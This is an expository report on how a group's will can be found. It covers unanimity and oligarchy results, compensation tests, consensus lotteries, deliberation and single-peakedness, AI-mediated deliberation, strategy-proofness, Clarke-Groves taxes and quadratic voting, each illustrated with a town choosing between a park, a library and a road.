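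People can also disagree about what the status quo entitles them to. Buchanan and Tullock discuss a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbourhood. If the residents suffer enough, they can agree to be taxed to pay for a filter, and the owners will consent. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that if no such scheme can win everyone's agreement, the harm is "only apparent and not real". But this assumes that the factory may go on smoking until everybody agrees otherwise. If the residents had a right to clean air, the owners would have to buy their consent, and poor residents who could never have paid for a filter might refuse to sell. *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, argues that a universal right of consent is impossible. If the residents and owners cannot agree, one side must accept an outcome it did not consent to, whether the smoke continues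 or stops.

One might limit the veto to people whom a change would harm. John Stuart Mill thought that a group should be free to do what its members agree on if it doesn't damage the interests of anyone outside, and that mere dislike is not damage. Mill's principle requires an account of people's interests separate from their preferences. Green (2019), in *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, found conditions under which preferences and interests are related closely enough that the principle permits exactly the same changes as unanimity.

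We could still try to turn unanimity into a collective ranking by placing x above y if everyone prefers x and calling them tied otherwise. This rule meets all of Arrow's conditions except that its ties are not transitive. For example, the library ties with both the original park and the version with fewer benches, even though everyone prefers the original park to that version.

This is one of the oligarchies that arise when ties need not be transitive. Gibbard (2014), in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, calls them liberum veto oligarchies, after the rule that let any member of the old Polish parliament stop its business.

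The proof that every such rule has oligarchs reuses part of Arrow's. A group that is decisive over one pair of options is still decisive over all of them, because that step needs only strict preferences to be transitive. Now take two decisive groups, G and H, and suppose people rank three options as follows:

- members of both groups: x, y, z
- members of G only: z, x, y
- members of H only: y, z, x
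- everyone else: z, y, x

Suppose G and H are decisive groups. Everyone in G prefers x to y, everyone in H prefers y to z, and only the people in both groups prefer x to z. Society then prefers x to y and y to z, so it prefers x to z. The overlap of two decisive groups is therefore decisive too. It can't be empty, or society would prefer x to z when everyone prefers z to x. By repeating this argument, we find that the people who belong to every decisive group, the oligarchs, are themselves a decisive group.

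Each oligarch also has a veto. Suppose that an oligarch prefers y to x but society prefers x to y. Add an option z that the oligarch ranks between y and x and everyone else ranks first. By the independence condition, society still prefers x to y. Everyone prefers z to x, so society does too, and by transitivity it prefers z to y. But everyone except the oligarch prefers z to y. So the others form a decisive group, which contradicts the assumption that the oligarch belongs to every decisive group.

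In *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (2014), Gibbard calls such a system "vastly unsatisfactory". Treating people alike gives everyone a veto again, and requiring slightly less than unanimity doesn't help, because supermajority preferences can cycle.

### Compensation that nobody pays

A town can pay people not to use their veto. If the park's supporters value it at 100 and its opponents would accept 60 to put up with it, any payment between those amounts makes the decision unanimous. In 1939, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed approving a change if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* notes that economists also call this the potential Pareto improvement test, and that the hypothetical payments are in goods or money, not utility.

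If the winners actually compensate the losers, everyone consents and the compensation test is unnecessary. If they don't, the losers have lost 60 and the winners have gained 100. Calling this better for the town as a whole means comparing people by their willingness to pay, which favours the rich.

The economist Tibor Scitovsky discovered in 1941 that the test can also contradict itself. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* describes cases where the test favors moving from one state to another and then favors moving back. This can happen with Ann and Ben, since Ann still ranks baskets by the product of apples and oranges and Ben by the sum.

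| | Ann has | Ben has | Ann's product | Ben's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard 1 | 3 apples, 3 oranges | 7 apples, 7 oranges | 9 | 14 |
| Orchard 2 | 4 apples, 15 oranges | 3 oranges | 60 | 3 |

Moving from orchard 1 to orchard 2 helps Ann and hurts Ben. But Ann could then give Ben 1 apple and 11 oranges. Ann's product would be 12 and Ben's sum 15, so both would be better off than in orchard 1, and the move passes the test. Moving back helps Ben and hurts Ann, but Ben could then give Ann 5 apples and 5 oranges. Ann's product would be 64 and Ben's sum 4, so both would be better off than in orchard 2, and this move passes too.

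Lozada (2021) shows that a version of the test can even approve a change that makes everyone worse off, if it increases the total amount of goods. Suppose Ann ranks her options by the number of apples times the number of oranges, and Ben ranks his by the total number of fruits. Ann has 4 of each fruit and Ben has 6 of each. The harvest then grows from 10 of each fruit to 12, but Ann ends up with 12 apples and 1 orange and Ben with 11 oranges. Ann's product falls from 16 to 12 and Ben's total from 12 to 11. The change passes because the larger harvest could have been divided in a way that benefited both.

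### Agreement across camps

Some organisations make decisions without requiring unanimity or simply counting votes. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, relies on "rough consensus". Pete Resnick's *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014) explains that a working group reaches it by addressing every objection, though it need not accommodate them all. Participants may hum to show which way they lean, but the hum is meant to start a discussion. By this standard, five supporters can prevail over a hundred opponents if the group has addressed all the opponents' objections.

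This works as well as it does because engineers share an aim and can often tell whether a technical problem has been solved. But somebody still has to decide when an objection has been answered. In 2025 the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein formally disputed a finding of consensus after the group responsible for web encryption took up a design he considered unsafe. The method would be even harder for the town to use, because a resident who just likes the library better has raised no objection that others could answer.

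Polis, an open-source tool that Taiwan has used in public consultations, looks for agreement between groups with different opinions. Participants write short statements and mark each other's "agree", "disagree" or "pass". The software groups people who vote alike, estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement, and multiplies these shares. Suppose one group has 80 members and the other has 20. A statement that 95% of the first group and 30% of the second agree with has 82 supporters and scores 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285. A statement that 60% of each group agree with has only 60 supporters, but scores 0.36 and ranks higher. The product favours the second statement for much the same reason that Nash's product favours balanced gains. It compares no utilities, but it gives a group of 20 as much influence as a group of 80, so the ranking depends on how the software divides the participants.

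In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to discuss the area's future. Jigsaw, the Google unit that analysed the results, reported that more than half of the nearly 4,000 ideas each had the agreement of at least 80% of respondents. But people can agree with a park, a library and a road without choosing between them, so a council with only one plot still wouldn't know which to build.

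Community Notes, on the social network X, applies a similar principle to notes that correct misleading posts. Contributors rate each note, and an algorithm predicts their ratings as

baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's leaning).

Community Notes estimates raters' leanings from the ratings themselves. Suppose the baseline is 0.5, raters are equally generous, and their leanings are −1 or 1. If everyone on one side rates a note 1 and everyone on the other rates it 0, the leanings account for the whole difference, and the note's helpfulness is 0. If both sides give it an average of 0.95, its helpfulness is 0.45. X publishes a note when its helpfulness reaches about 0.4. Leaving aside refinements, the one-sided note stays hidden even if its supporters outnumber its critics nine to one.

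*Community Notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that posts received about 46% fewer reposts after a note appeared, but only about 11% fewer over their whole life, because notes tend to arrive late. *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) examines 1.9 million notes and raters in 13 countries. It concludes that the system identifies each country's main political divide but, by design, fails to moderate the most polarizing content. An algorithm that publishes only what both camps accept has nothing to publish where they disagree most, which is usually where people want to know the popular will.

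### A lottery if agreement fails

What people will agree to depends on what happens if they don't agree. Suppose that 55% of a town want A and 45% want B, and each side values its favourite at 1, the other side's favourite at 0 and a compromise, C, at 0.8. If the town falls back on a majority vote when it can't reach consensus, the larger side will block C and get A. If it falls back on the status quo, anyone who prefers the status quo to C will block C.

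Heitzig and Simmons (2010), in *Some chance for consensus*, propose a lottery instead. Each voter names one option on a consensus ballot and a favourite on a fallback ballot. If all the consensus ballots name the same option, it wins. Otherwise, the town draws one fallback ballot at random and adopts the option on it. A member of the larger side who blocks C faces a 55% chance of A and a 45% chance of B, which is worth 0.55. The same lottery is worth 0.45 to a member of the smaller side. Both prefer C, which is worth 0.8 to each.

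This rule uses strength of preference, since a ranking wouldn't show whether a voter prefers C to the lottery. But it compares each option only with the same person's other options, so multiplying one side's utilities by a thousand would change nothing. The rule gives each voter control of an equal share of the probability, which is again a principle of equal say.

Heitzig and Simmons prove that nobody gains by misreporting a favourite. If some option is at least as good as the lottery for everyone and better for someone, the only outcomes that no group would want to deviate from are options, or mixtures of them, that everyone likes at least as much as the lottery. Voters may have to coordinate to reach such an outcome, because if two people name something other than C on their consensus ballots, neither can bring about agreement by changing only their own ballot.

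The town at the start of this report has no compromise that every group prefers to the lottery. Drawing a ballot at random gives each project a one-in-three chance, which is worth 0.6 to group 1, 0.43 to group 2 and 0.47 to group 3, but every project is worth 0 to one of the groups. A park with a small library that each group valued at 0.7 would win if someone proposed it. When there are several compromises, unanimity may not settle which to choose. If a second compromise, D, is worth 0.9 to the larger side and 0.6 to the smaller, everyone prefers both C and D to the lottery, but the sides disagree about which is better. In one variant, Heitzig and Simmons let a randomly drawn ballot choose among the options that everybody rates at least as highly as the lottery.

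Refusing to compare people's utilities also has a drawback. Suppose C were worth 0.5 to each person on the larger side and 0.95 to each person on the smaller. If these numbers were on a common scale, a town of 100 would get a total of 70.25 from C and only 55 from A. But the larger side would block C, because the lottery is worth 0.55 to each of them and C only 0.5.

One determined opponent can force a lottery under the basic method, so it suits small groups. Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024), in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus*, developed MaxParC, a version for partial consensus. Voters rate every option from 0 to 100, and a rating of 26 means that the voter approves the option if fewer than 26% of voters don't. The method then draws a ballot at random and picks the most widely approved option among those that voter approves. Suppose that factions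 of 40%, 35% and 25% have different favourites, and the first two value a compromise at 0.8, where their own favourite is worth 1 and the other factions' favourites 0. If they rate the compromise 26 and the third faction rejects it, it has a 75% chance and the third faction's favourite has 25%. The first two factions expect 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, instead of 0.40 and 0.35 from drawing favourites. If either faction withdraws its support, the other's condition fails and its votes return to its own favourite, so neither can exploit the other.

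In almost 3 million simulated decisions, voters' average satisfaction was 61% with MaxParC and about 67% with plurality voting, on a scale where 0% is a voter's least preferred option and 100% the favourite. That scale is the zero-one rule, so even this evaluation needed a convention for comparing people. MaxParC picked a winner with certainty in only about 19% of cases. Heitzig and colleagues recommend it for frequent, minor decisions, where good and bad luck can average out, and not for large elections.

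Heitzig and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 616 people voted in groups of five on how to share out money. After trying both methods, 32% chose MaxParC over plurality voting, although more than two thirds had called MaxParC fair. They had calculated that 44.8% would choose it if everyone were rational and self-interested. People whose interests usually matched the majority's were significantly more likely to choose plurality voting, so a group whose members already know who is in the majority may be unable to agree to use a consensus method.

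## Can deliberation make preferences fit together?

Consensus methods leave people's preferences as they are and use a rule that can handle them. Deliberative democrats hope that discussion before the vote will change the preferences, so that plain majority rule gives a coherent answer. A small change can be enough. Group 3 in the town ranks the road first, the park second and the library last. If its members came to prefer the library to the park, the cycle would disappear. Groups 2 and 3 would then prefer both the library and the road to the park, and groups 1 and 2 would prefer the library to the road. The majority ranking would be library, road, park, although each group would still have a different favourite.

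### Black's theorem

The Scottish economist Duncan Black explained in 1948 why this works. Preferences are single-peaked if we can place the options on a line so that each person likes options less the further they lie from their favourite in either direction. Preferences over tax rates are an example. In the town, the line runs from park to library to road. Group 1's favourite is at the left end, group 2's is in the middle, and group 3's is at the right end. Group 3's original ranking did not fit this line because it put both ends above the middle.

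Black proved that if preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority rule gives a transitive ranking with the median voter's favourite, m, at the top. Suppose x is any option to the left of m. Voters whose favourite is m prefer it to x, and so do voters whose favourite lies further right, because x is further from their favourite in the same direction. Together they are more than half of the voters. The same reasoning covers options to the right, so m beats every other option. Preferences are still single-peaked after m is removed, so one of the remaining options beats all the others and takes second place, and so on down the list.

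The number of voters has to be odd because ties can make the ranking inconsistent. If one voter ranks A, B, C and another ranks B, C, A, both voters prefer B to C, but A ties with both B and C.

Black's result needs no cardinal utilities and no comparison between people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, majority rule on single-peaked preferences meets all of Arrow's conditions except the requirement to handle every possible profile. With three options and no ties, preferences are single-peaked exactly when at least one option is nobody's last choice, since that option can go in the middle of the line. The town's preferences are not single-peaked, because every option is some group's last choice.

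### Agreeing on what the question is

Riker accepted that voters with a shared view of the political dimension would escape cycles, but he expected this only for "issues of minor importance". In *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, List (2017) contrasts this with the more hopeful view developed by the political theorists David Miller (1992) and John Dryzek and List himself (2003). They expect discussion to help people agree on what an issue is about, even if they still disagree about the answer. Theorists call this meta-agreement. It doesn't require unanimity, which few real organisations achieve.

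According to the theory, people who have to defend their preferences in public must give reasons that others can accept, and this leads them towards the same few considerations. People discussing electricity, for example, may come to see the choice as one between low cost and clean air. They learn that coal is cheap and dirty, natural gas is cleaner but costs more, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive (this was the usual picture when the theory appeared). Each person then picks a favourite point on the line from coal to wind and likes the other sources less the further they are from it. One person may rank wind, gas, coal and another coal, gas, wind, but nobody puts gas last, so majority preferences can't cycle.

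### The evidence from deliberative polls

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested this claim with deliberative polls. In such a poll, organisers interview a random sample of the public about an issue, then invite them to spend a weekend discussing it. Participants read balanced briefing papers, talk in small groups under neutral moderators, and question experts who disagree with each other. At the end they answer the original questions again.

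The test covered nine polls of 132 to 343 people each, who ranked options on thirteen issues in total. Six polls were about electricity in Texas, and three of those also asked about broader goals for the supply. Of the other three, one was about the Australian head of state, one was about the British monarchy, and one, in New Haven, Connecticut, was about the size of the airport and the sharing of property taxes between towns.

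The measure of fit was

S = m/n,

where n is the number of participants and m is the largest number of them whose rankings all fit one line. S can't fall to zero, because some line always suits a good many people. If nobody is indifferent between options, S is at least 2/3 with three options, 1/3 with four and 2/15 with five. The town is at the minimum, since any line fits only two of its three groups.

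| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Average S before | Average S after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (Texas electricity policies, New Haven taxes) | 7 | 0.486 | 0.627 |
| Moderate (Texas electricity goals) | 3 | 0.308 | 0.424 |
| High (airport, monarchy, Australian head of state) | 3 | 0.751 | 0.745 |

S rose by an average of 0.101 across the thirteen issues. The largest rise, from 0.515 to 0.803, was on tax sharing, where the options already ran in a natural order from full local control to compulsory sharing. On average, S did not rise on the three prominent issues.

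List and colleagues expected this because they thought everyday debate had already made preferences on prominent issues fit together. I doubt that explanation. The prominent issues had only three options each, so their average of 0.751 was just a quarter of the way from the minimum to a perfect fit. The low-attention issues started almost as far along, at 23%, and then improved a great deal.

The rise in S did not come from people agreeing on the answer. In one Texas poll, conservation had 112 of 156 first choices before the weekend and 79 of 225 afterwards, yet S rose from 0.374 to 0.496. Learning seems to matter. On the ten issues where List and colleagues could measure knowledge, S rose by 0.147 among participants who ended up well informed and by 0.052 among the rest. On the prominent issues, it rose by 0.081 among the well informed and fell by 0.106 among the rest. This counts against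 the suspicion that participants merely copied the rankings of politicians they liked.

There is also some evidence that the discussion itself caused the change. In New Haven, half of the participants discussed taxes first and half the airport. In each group, S on the tax question rose mainly or entirely while that group was discussing taxes.

However, all thirteen issues had a majority winner before anyone deliberated, so the weekends had no cycles to remove. This fits the evidence that cycles are rare in large electorates. The polls therefore show preferences moving in a direction that makes cycles less likely, but they don't show discussion removing a cycle that already existed.

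### How much people must agree on

Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, argue that this kind of agreement requires more than it appears to. Suppose everyone agrees a choice is about productivity. Nobody will argue for the least productive option, so people who also agree on the facts will rank the options identically. To leave room for disagreement, the group must settle on two values, such as productivity and fairness, and treat them as exact opposites, so that the more productive option is always the less fair one. People must also mean the same thing by each word and agree on how productive and how fair each option is.

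Many political disputes are about these matters. People who all appeal to gender equality disagree about whether mandatory maternity leave promotes it. Ordinary agreement can be easier, because people can support the same policy for different reasons. In Ottonelli and Porello's example, feminists who support abortion rights might back a ban on a particular procedure because they think it unsafe, while making clear that they reject the other reasons for banning it.

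Ottonelli and Porello also object that the theory makes people who don't fit the line look irrational. Suppose the town agrees that its decision is about traffic, but a member of group 3 still puts the library last. This person may also care about something else, such as cost, in which case the town never really agreed on what the question was.

These objections weaken the explanation more than the result. Black's theorem requires rankings that fit a line, whatever people's reasons for them, and Ottonelli and Porello accept that discussion may well produce such rankings. But without a shared understanding of the line, the median option is harder to present as a compromise between two sides.

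### Discussion that creates a cycle

Discussion can also make majorities less coherent. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated deliberation in groups whose members were strongly biased towards their own opinions, and found that it tended to create irrational group preferences rather than remove them.

Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, explains the model and replicates part of it. Participants take turns to announce their rankings. After each announcement, every listener adopts the ranking r that minimises

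√(b × d(own, r)² + (1 − b) × d(announced, r)²),

where b is the listener's bias towards their own view. In one version, the distance d between two rankings is the number of pairs of options that they order differently.

In the town, deliberation can also bring the cycle back. Suppose group 3 has already moved to road, library, park, so that the library wins. A member of group 1 now announces park, library, road, and everyone's bias is 0.8. Group 2 differs from the announcement on two pairs. Staying gives 0.2 × 2² = 0.8 under the square root and moving one step gives 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, so group 2 stays. Group 3 differs on all three pairs. Staying gives 0.2 × 3² = 1.8 and moving one step gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 2² = 1.6, so group 3 moves one step. One of its two equally good moves is to road, park, library, which would undo the earlier agreement and restore the cycle.

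In this model people exchange rankings without reasons, so it can't represent a group working out what an issue is about. Sahrani added agents who also discuss where each candidate stands on several policies, and deliberation then reduced cycles and raised S. But when Sahrani compared the model with data from *America in One Room*, a deliberative poll in the United States, giving extra influence to well-informed participants did not produce the best match to the changes of opinion.

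List also describes an impossibility theorem about discussion. Suppose a method of discussion must accept any set of rankings, turn them into coherent rankings, preserve any existing unanimity, and not always disregard people's own earlier views. Suppose also that people's later preferences between two options may depend only on everyone's earlier preferences between those two. With more than two options, the only method that meets these demands leaves every ranking unchanged. List thinks the last demand is too strict, because someone may reasonably change their mind about the park and the road after hearing what others think of the library. Without that demand, discussion can change minds, but people can also influence others by misreporting their preferences.

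### Issues with two dimensions

People may agree completely that an issue involves two separate questions. Suppose the town must decide how much to spend on parks and how much on roads. Group 1 wants to spend 20 on each, group 2 wants 30 on parks and 20 on roads, and group 3 wants 20 on parks and 30 on roads. If budgets are plotted on a plane with parks on one axis and roads on the other, each group prefers budgets closer to its ideal. The council starts with 23 for each and holds seven votes, each between the current budget and a new one.

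| Vote | New budget (parks, roads) | Groups in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26, 26 | 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 26, 15 | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | 15, 15 | 1 and 3 |
| 4 | 34, 34 | 2 and 3 |
| 5 | 34, 7 | 1 and 2 |
| 6 | 7, 7 | 1 and 3 |
| 7 | 42, 42 | 2 and 3 |

Every vote passes by two groups to one, yet all three groups like the final budget much less than the one they started with. Group 1 starts about 4 units from its ideal budget and ends about 31 away.

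Each step works the same way. If we reflect the current budget in the straight line joining two groups' ideals, both groups find the reflection exactly as good as the original, so both prefer a budget slightly short of the reflection to the current one. Repeating this with different pairs of groups moves the budget steadily outwards. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when an issue has two or more dimensions and voters judge options by how far they are from their ideals, a series of majority votes can lead from almost any starting point to any other, unless the voters' ideals happen to balance around a single point.

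The council can avoid this by voting on one dimension at a time. If it votes on parks and then on roads, the medians are 20 and 20. But if it votes on total spending and then on how much more parks should get than roads, the medians are 50 and 0, so each budget gets 25. Both procedures are stable, but the same preferences give different results because the council divided the question differently. McKelvey's theorem predicts committees' behaviour poorly, since laboratory votes usually end near the centre, as Mackie points out. But it does mean that discussion has to reduce an issue to one dimension before Black's theorem can help.

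### What the median ignores

Even when discussion succeeds, the result doesn't depend on how strongly people feel. Suppose five residents want tax rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. The median is 30%, and it stays at 30% if the last two come to want 80% and 90%.

The same property protects the vote from exaggeration, whereas adding up reported utilities rewards it. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that nobody can gain by misreporting single-peaked preferences to a rule that picks the median. The resident who wants 40% gains nothing by asking for 90%, and asking for less than 30% could only move the result further from 40%.

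Suppose that after the discussion, group 3 in the town has utilities of 1 for the road, 0.4 for the library and 0 for the park. If the groups' units are equal, the library has the highest total, 2.2, and also wins the majority vote. If group 3's unit is more than two and a half times as large as the others', the road has the highest total, but the library still wins the vote. Someone who thinks the popular will depends on strength of preference can therefore accept Black's theorem and still deny that the median voter's favourite is what the people want.

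### A machine that drafts the agreement

In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and their colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published an experiment in *Science* that used a language model as a mediator, which they called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of small groups each wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted several statements of common ground, predicted how each member would rank them, and applied a voting rule to the predicted rankings to choose one. Members then criticized the statement in writing, and the system revised it.

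The experiments involved 5,734 people, who preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Groups tended to move towards a shared position afterwards. The successful statements gave weight to dissenting views while respecting the majority's position. The system used a 2022 language model far weaker than current ones, so its drafts are a poor guide to what such tools can do now. In a 2025 essay, Tessler and colleagues suggested that AI mediation might let large numbers of people deliberate on equal terms, but said that serious empirical, technical and theoretical problems remained.

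The method has several weaknesses as a way to define a popular will. Participants wrote to a machine and did not have to defend their preferences to each other, though that is how discussion is supposed to bring people to a common view of the question. The voting rule combines rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies to it too. A statement that everybody endorses can also leave the choice open, as the widely shared ideas collected with Polis did. All three groups in the town might endorse a paragraph about the value of green space, learning and good transport, and still want different things built on the plot.

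### Finding a will or making one

The majority winner changed on eight of the thirteen issues in the deliberative polls, so deliberation did not simply reveal a majority ranking that already existed. A defender of deliberation could answer that it revealed what people would want if they were better informed. If so, separate groups that discuss the same question should reach similar answers.

The Texas polls allow a rough test. Before the weekends, the majority winner was renewable energy in four of the six polls and conservation in the other two. Afterwards it was conservation in five and renewable energy in one. This is some evidence that the discussions uncovered a shared preference, although similar briefing papers could have had the same effect. But the groups did not come to see the issue in the same way. Three of the polls offered the same four options, and the line that best fit people's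 preferences afterwards was different in each.

In the town, the line that people settle on decides everything. The table shows three discussions that would each end the cycle.

| What the discussion is about | Order of the options | Group that must adjust | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | park, library, road | 3 | library |
| Cost | park, road, library | 1 | road |
| Noise | library, park, road | 2 | park |

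In each case, one group swaps its second and third choices and nobody changes their favourite. All three considerations are reasonable, so whoever chooses the topic of the meeting can choose the winner, much as whoever set the order of votes could when majorities cycled. Discussion here is better described as creating a popular will than as discovering one.

Even when separate discussions converge, the result primarily reflects the views of the people who took part. Before the Australian poll, 170 participants most wanted a republic with a directly elected president and 69 most wanted one with a president appointed by parliament. Afterwards, the numbers were 67 and 209, and the appointed president had become the majority winner. About 55% of the country's voters rejected that proposal in the 1999 referendum.

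## Can demand revealed by payments or vote budgets replace stated utilities?

A majority vote, even after deliberation, counts a resident who slightly prefers the library the same as one who strongly prefers it. Markets record strength of preference better, because people who want something more will give up more to get it. If a loaf of bread costs 4 dollars, everyone who buys one values it at 4 dollars or more. Customers gain nothing by pretending not to want bread, since they would go home without any. If the town could learn in a similar way what a park or a road is worth to its residents, it would not need to ask them for utilities.

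### Why people misstate what they would pay

A bridge is harder to price than a loaf of bread because everyone can use it once it exists. In 1919 the economist Erik Lindahl proposed that each person pay for a shared good according to how much they value it. In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson pointed out that this gives people a selfish reason to understate how much they value it.

The bridge in the earlier example costs 90 and is worth 60, 40 and 10 to three residents. If they share the cost in proportion to the values they report, and all are honest, the first resident pays 90 × 60/110, or about 49. By reporting 45, the first resident would pay only 90 × 45/95, or about 43, and still get the bridge. But if the second resident also understates and reports 30, the reported values add up to 85, which is less than the cost, and the town doesn't build a bridge that is worth 110. If the town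 instead charges everyone 30 whatever they report, the first two residents have a reason to exaggerate.

Voting has a similar weakness. Suppose each group in the town has one member, and the council holds a vote between the library and the road, then one between the winner and the park. If everyone votes honestly, the library beats the road and then loses to the park, which is group 2's last choice. If group 2 instead votes against the library, its favourite, in the first round, the road wins and goes on to beat the park, so group 2 gets its second choice.

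Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, proved that this problem is general. Suppose a voting rule accepts any set of rankings, picks one winner without using chance, and has at least three options that can win. Then either one voter is a dictator, whose favourite among those options always wins, or some voter can sometimes get a better result by reporting a false ranking.

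One proof uses Arrow's theorem. For any two options, we move both to the top of everybody's ranking without changing anyone's order between them, and see which one the rule picks. If nobody can ever gain by lying, these choices form a collective ranking that meets Arrow's other conditions, so it has a dictator. Gibbard also covered ballots that use scores or amounts instead of rankings. If three or more outcomes are possible and there is no dictator, then for some preferences a voter's best ballot depends on what the others do. Collecting utilities on the ballot therefore doesn't remove the problem of strategic voting.

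The theorem assumes that people may rank the possible results in any order. It doesn't apply to Black's median rule because single-peaked preferences exclude some orders. If a result consists of a project and a bill, the theorem doesn't apply either, because we can assume that everyone prefers a smaller bill for the same project, which excludes many rankings.

### A tax on changing the result

Edward Clarke in 1971 and Theodore Groves in 1973 independently found a way to use payments to reveal demand. Neither knew that the economist William Vickrey had described a similar mechanism in 1961. In *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices* (1976), Tideman and Tullock proposed using it for public decisions. Each voter states which of two options they prefer and the most they would pay to get it. The option with the larger total wins. A voter pays only if their vote changes the result,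 and then pays the net loss that the other voters report.

Suppose one resident values A over B by 60 dollars, and two others value B over A by 30 and 20. A wins 60 to 50, although two of the three residents prefer B. Without the first resident, B would have won 50 to 0, so the first resident pays 50 dollars, for a net gain of 10 dollars. The other two pay nothing, because A would have won without either of them.

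The first resident's report affects whether A wins but not the tax, which depends only on the other two residents' reports. Any report above 50 leads to the same result and the same tax. By reporting less than 50, the resident would give up a gain of 10. If A were worth only 45 to this resident, reporting 60 would mean paying 50 for something worth 45. The losers can't do better by lying either. The resident with 30 at stake could make B win by reporting more than 40, but would then pay 60 − 20 = 40 for a result worth 30. Whatever the others report, each voter does at least as well by reporting honestly as by lying.

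The method also works with more than two options. Tideman and Tullock give an example in which three voters have the same rankings as the three groups in the town, so majorities cycle. With the options renamed, it looks like this:

| | Park | Library | Road | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | $50 | $20 | $0 | $30 |
| Resident 2 | $0 | $60 | $20 | $0 |
| Resident 3 | $40 | $0 | $50 | $30 |
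| Total | $90 | $80 | $70 | |

The park wins. Without resident 1, the road would have beaten the park by 70 to 40, so resident 1 pays the difference of 30. Without resident 3, the library would have beaten the park by 80 to 50, so resident 3 also pays 30. Resident 2 pays nothing because the park would have won without them.

The totals can't cycle if each voter values all the options on a single dollar scale. Real willingness to pay doesn't always fit such a scale. Someone might pay 22 dollars to have the library instead of the road and 32 to have the park instead of the library, but only 50 to have the park instead of the road, because spending the first 22 leaves less for the rest. Suppose a second voter has the opposite preferences and would pay 21, 31 and 51 dollars in the same three comparisons. Then the park beats the library by 32 to 31, the library beats the road by 22 to 21, and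 the road beats the park by 51 to 50. Tideman and Tullock avoid this by making voters report a single scale, even if it slightly misstates what they would pay for some pairs.

### Where the money goes, and who can avoid paying

The first resident's 50-dollar tax can't go to the losers, because they could then gain by overstating their values. If they shared it equally, the resident who values B at 20 could report 29. A would still win, by 60 to 59, but the tax would rise to 59, and each loser would receive 4.50 more. To keep reports honest, the town has to waste the money or give it to people who don't vote. Tideman and Tullock suggest that two communities might exchange their surpluses. They also estimate that the taxes shrink as the electorate grows, and that if all US citizens had voted this way on the federal budget of the time, the taxes would have totaled about 2,000 dollars, or a thousandth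 of a cent per person.

Small taxes also mean that each person's report rarely changes the decision, and Tideman and Tullock concede that voters would have little reason to take part or study the options. In small groups, the taxes are considerable. Tideman tried the method in student fraternities, where it changed about 10% of decisions. According to *Clarke-Groves-Tideman-Tullock "perfect" scheme for voting-with-money*, members' reported benefit rose by about 2.25%, but the taxes took 3.04%.

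Collusion is a more serious weakness. Suppose the two residents who prefer B agree to report 100 each. B wins by 200 to 60. B would still have won by 100 to 60 without either one of them, so neither alone changes the result and neither pays anything, even though they have beaten a resident whose stake is larger than theirs combined. Tideman and Tullock admit that coalitions can exploit the method, as they can every other method of collective choice the two knew of. When the vote is about how much of a shared good to buy, they calculate that each member's gain grows with the square of the number of other members.

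The method can also harm honest people. Tideman and Tullock imagine a proposal to demolish someone's house and make the site a park. If the neighbours report a larger gain than the owner's loss, the owner loses the house and gets no compensation, because promising compensation would lead people to overstate their losses. Majority rule permits the same thing, and in both cases the remedy is a constitutional limit on what people may propose. Vickrey warned about the practical difficulties of his scheme, and Lalley and Weyl conclude in *Quadratic Voting* that it was usually impractical.

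### Votes at a rising price

Arrow helped solve the problem of the wasted money in 1979 by describing a version in which voters pay for the expected effect of their report on others, instead of its actual effect. They then receive a refund that depends only on what other people pay. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had the same idea independently. The payments depend in a complicated way on what everyone expects of everyone else, but *One Man, One Bid* (Goeree and Zhang, 2016) shows that in a large electorate each person simply pays an amount proportional to the square of their bid.

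The economist Glen Weyl had arrived at the same price by a different route and called the method quadratic voting. People buy votes, v votes cost v², and the side with more votes wins. One vote costs 1 dollar, two cost 4 and three cost 9. Let s be a voter's stake, the amount they would pay to get their preferred result for certain, and suppose each vote raises the chance of that result by p. The expected gain from buying v votes is

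p·s·v − v².

An extra vote brings p·s and costs about 2v, so the voter buys votes until the two are equal, which happens at

v = p·s/2.

If p is the same for everyone, people buy votes in proportion to their stakes, and the side with the larger total stake wins. For example, if p is one in a thousand, voters with stakes of $6,000, $3,000 and $2,000 buy 3, 1.5 and 1 votes, paying $9, $2.25 and $1. In a large electorate, two voters with stakes of $3,000 each cancel out one opposing voter with a stake of $6,000.

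Votes are proportional to stakes only if their total cost grows with the square of the number bought. If every vote cost the same, voters whose gain per vote exceeded the price would buy as many as they could afford, and everyone else would buy none. The few with the largest stakes and the most money would decide. If v votes cost v³, votes would grow with the square root of the stake, so a voter with four times the stake would buy only twice as many.

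The derivation assumes that every vote has the same chance of changing the outcome. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014), by Steven Lalley and Weyl, proves that this is not exactly true when all voters respond sensibly to each other, but that the resulting inefficiency disappears as the electorate grows.

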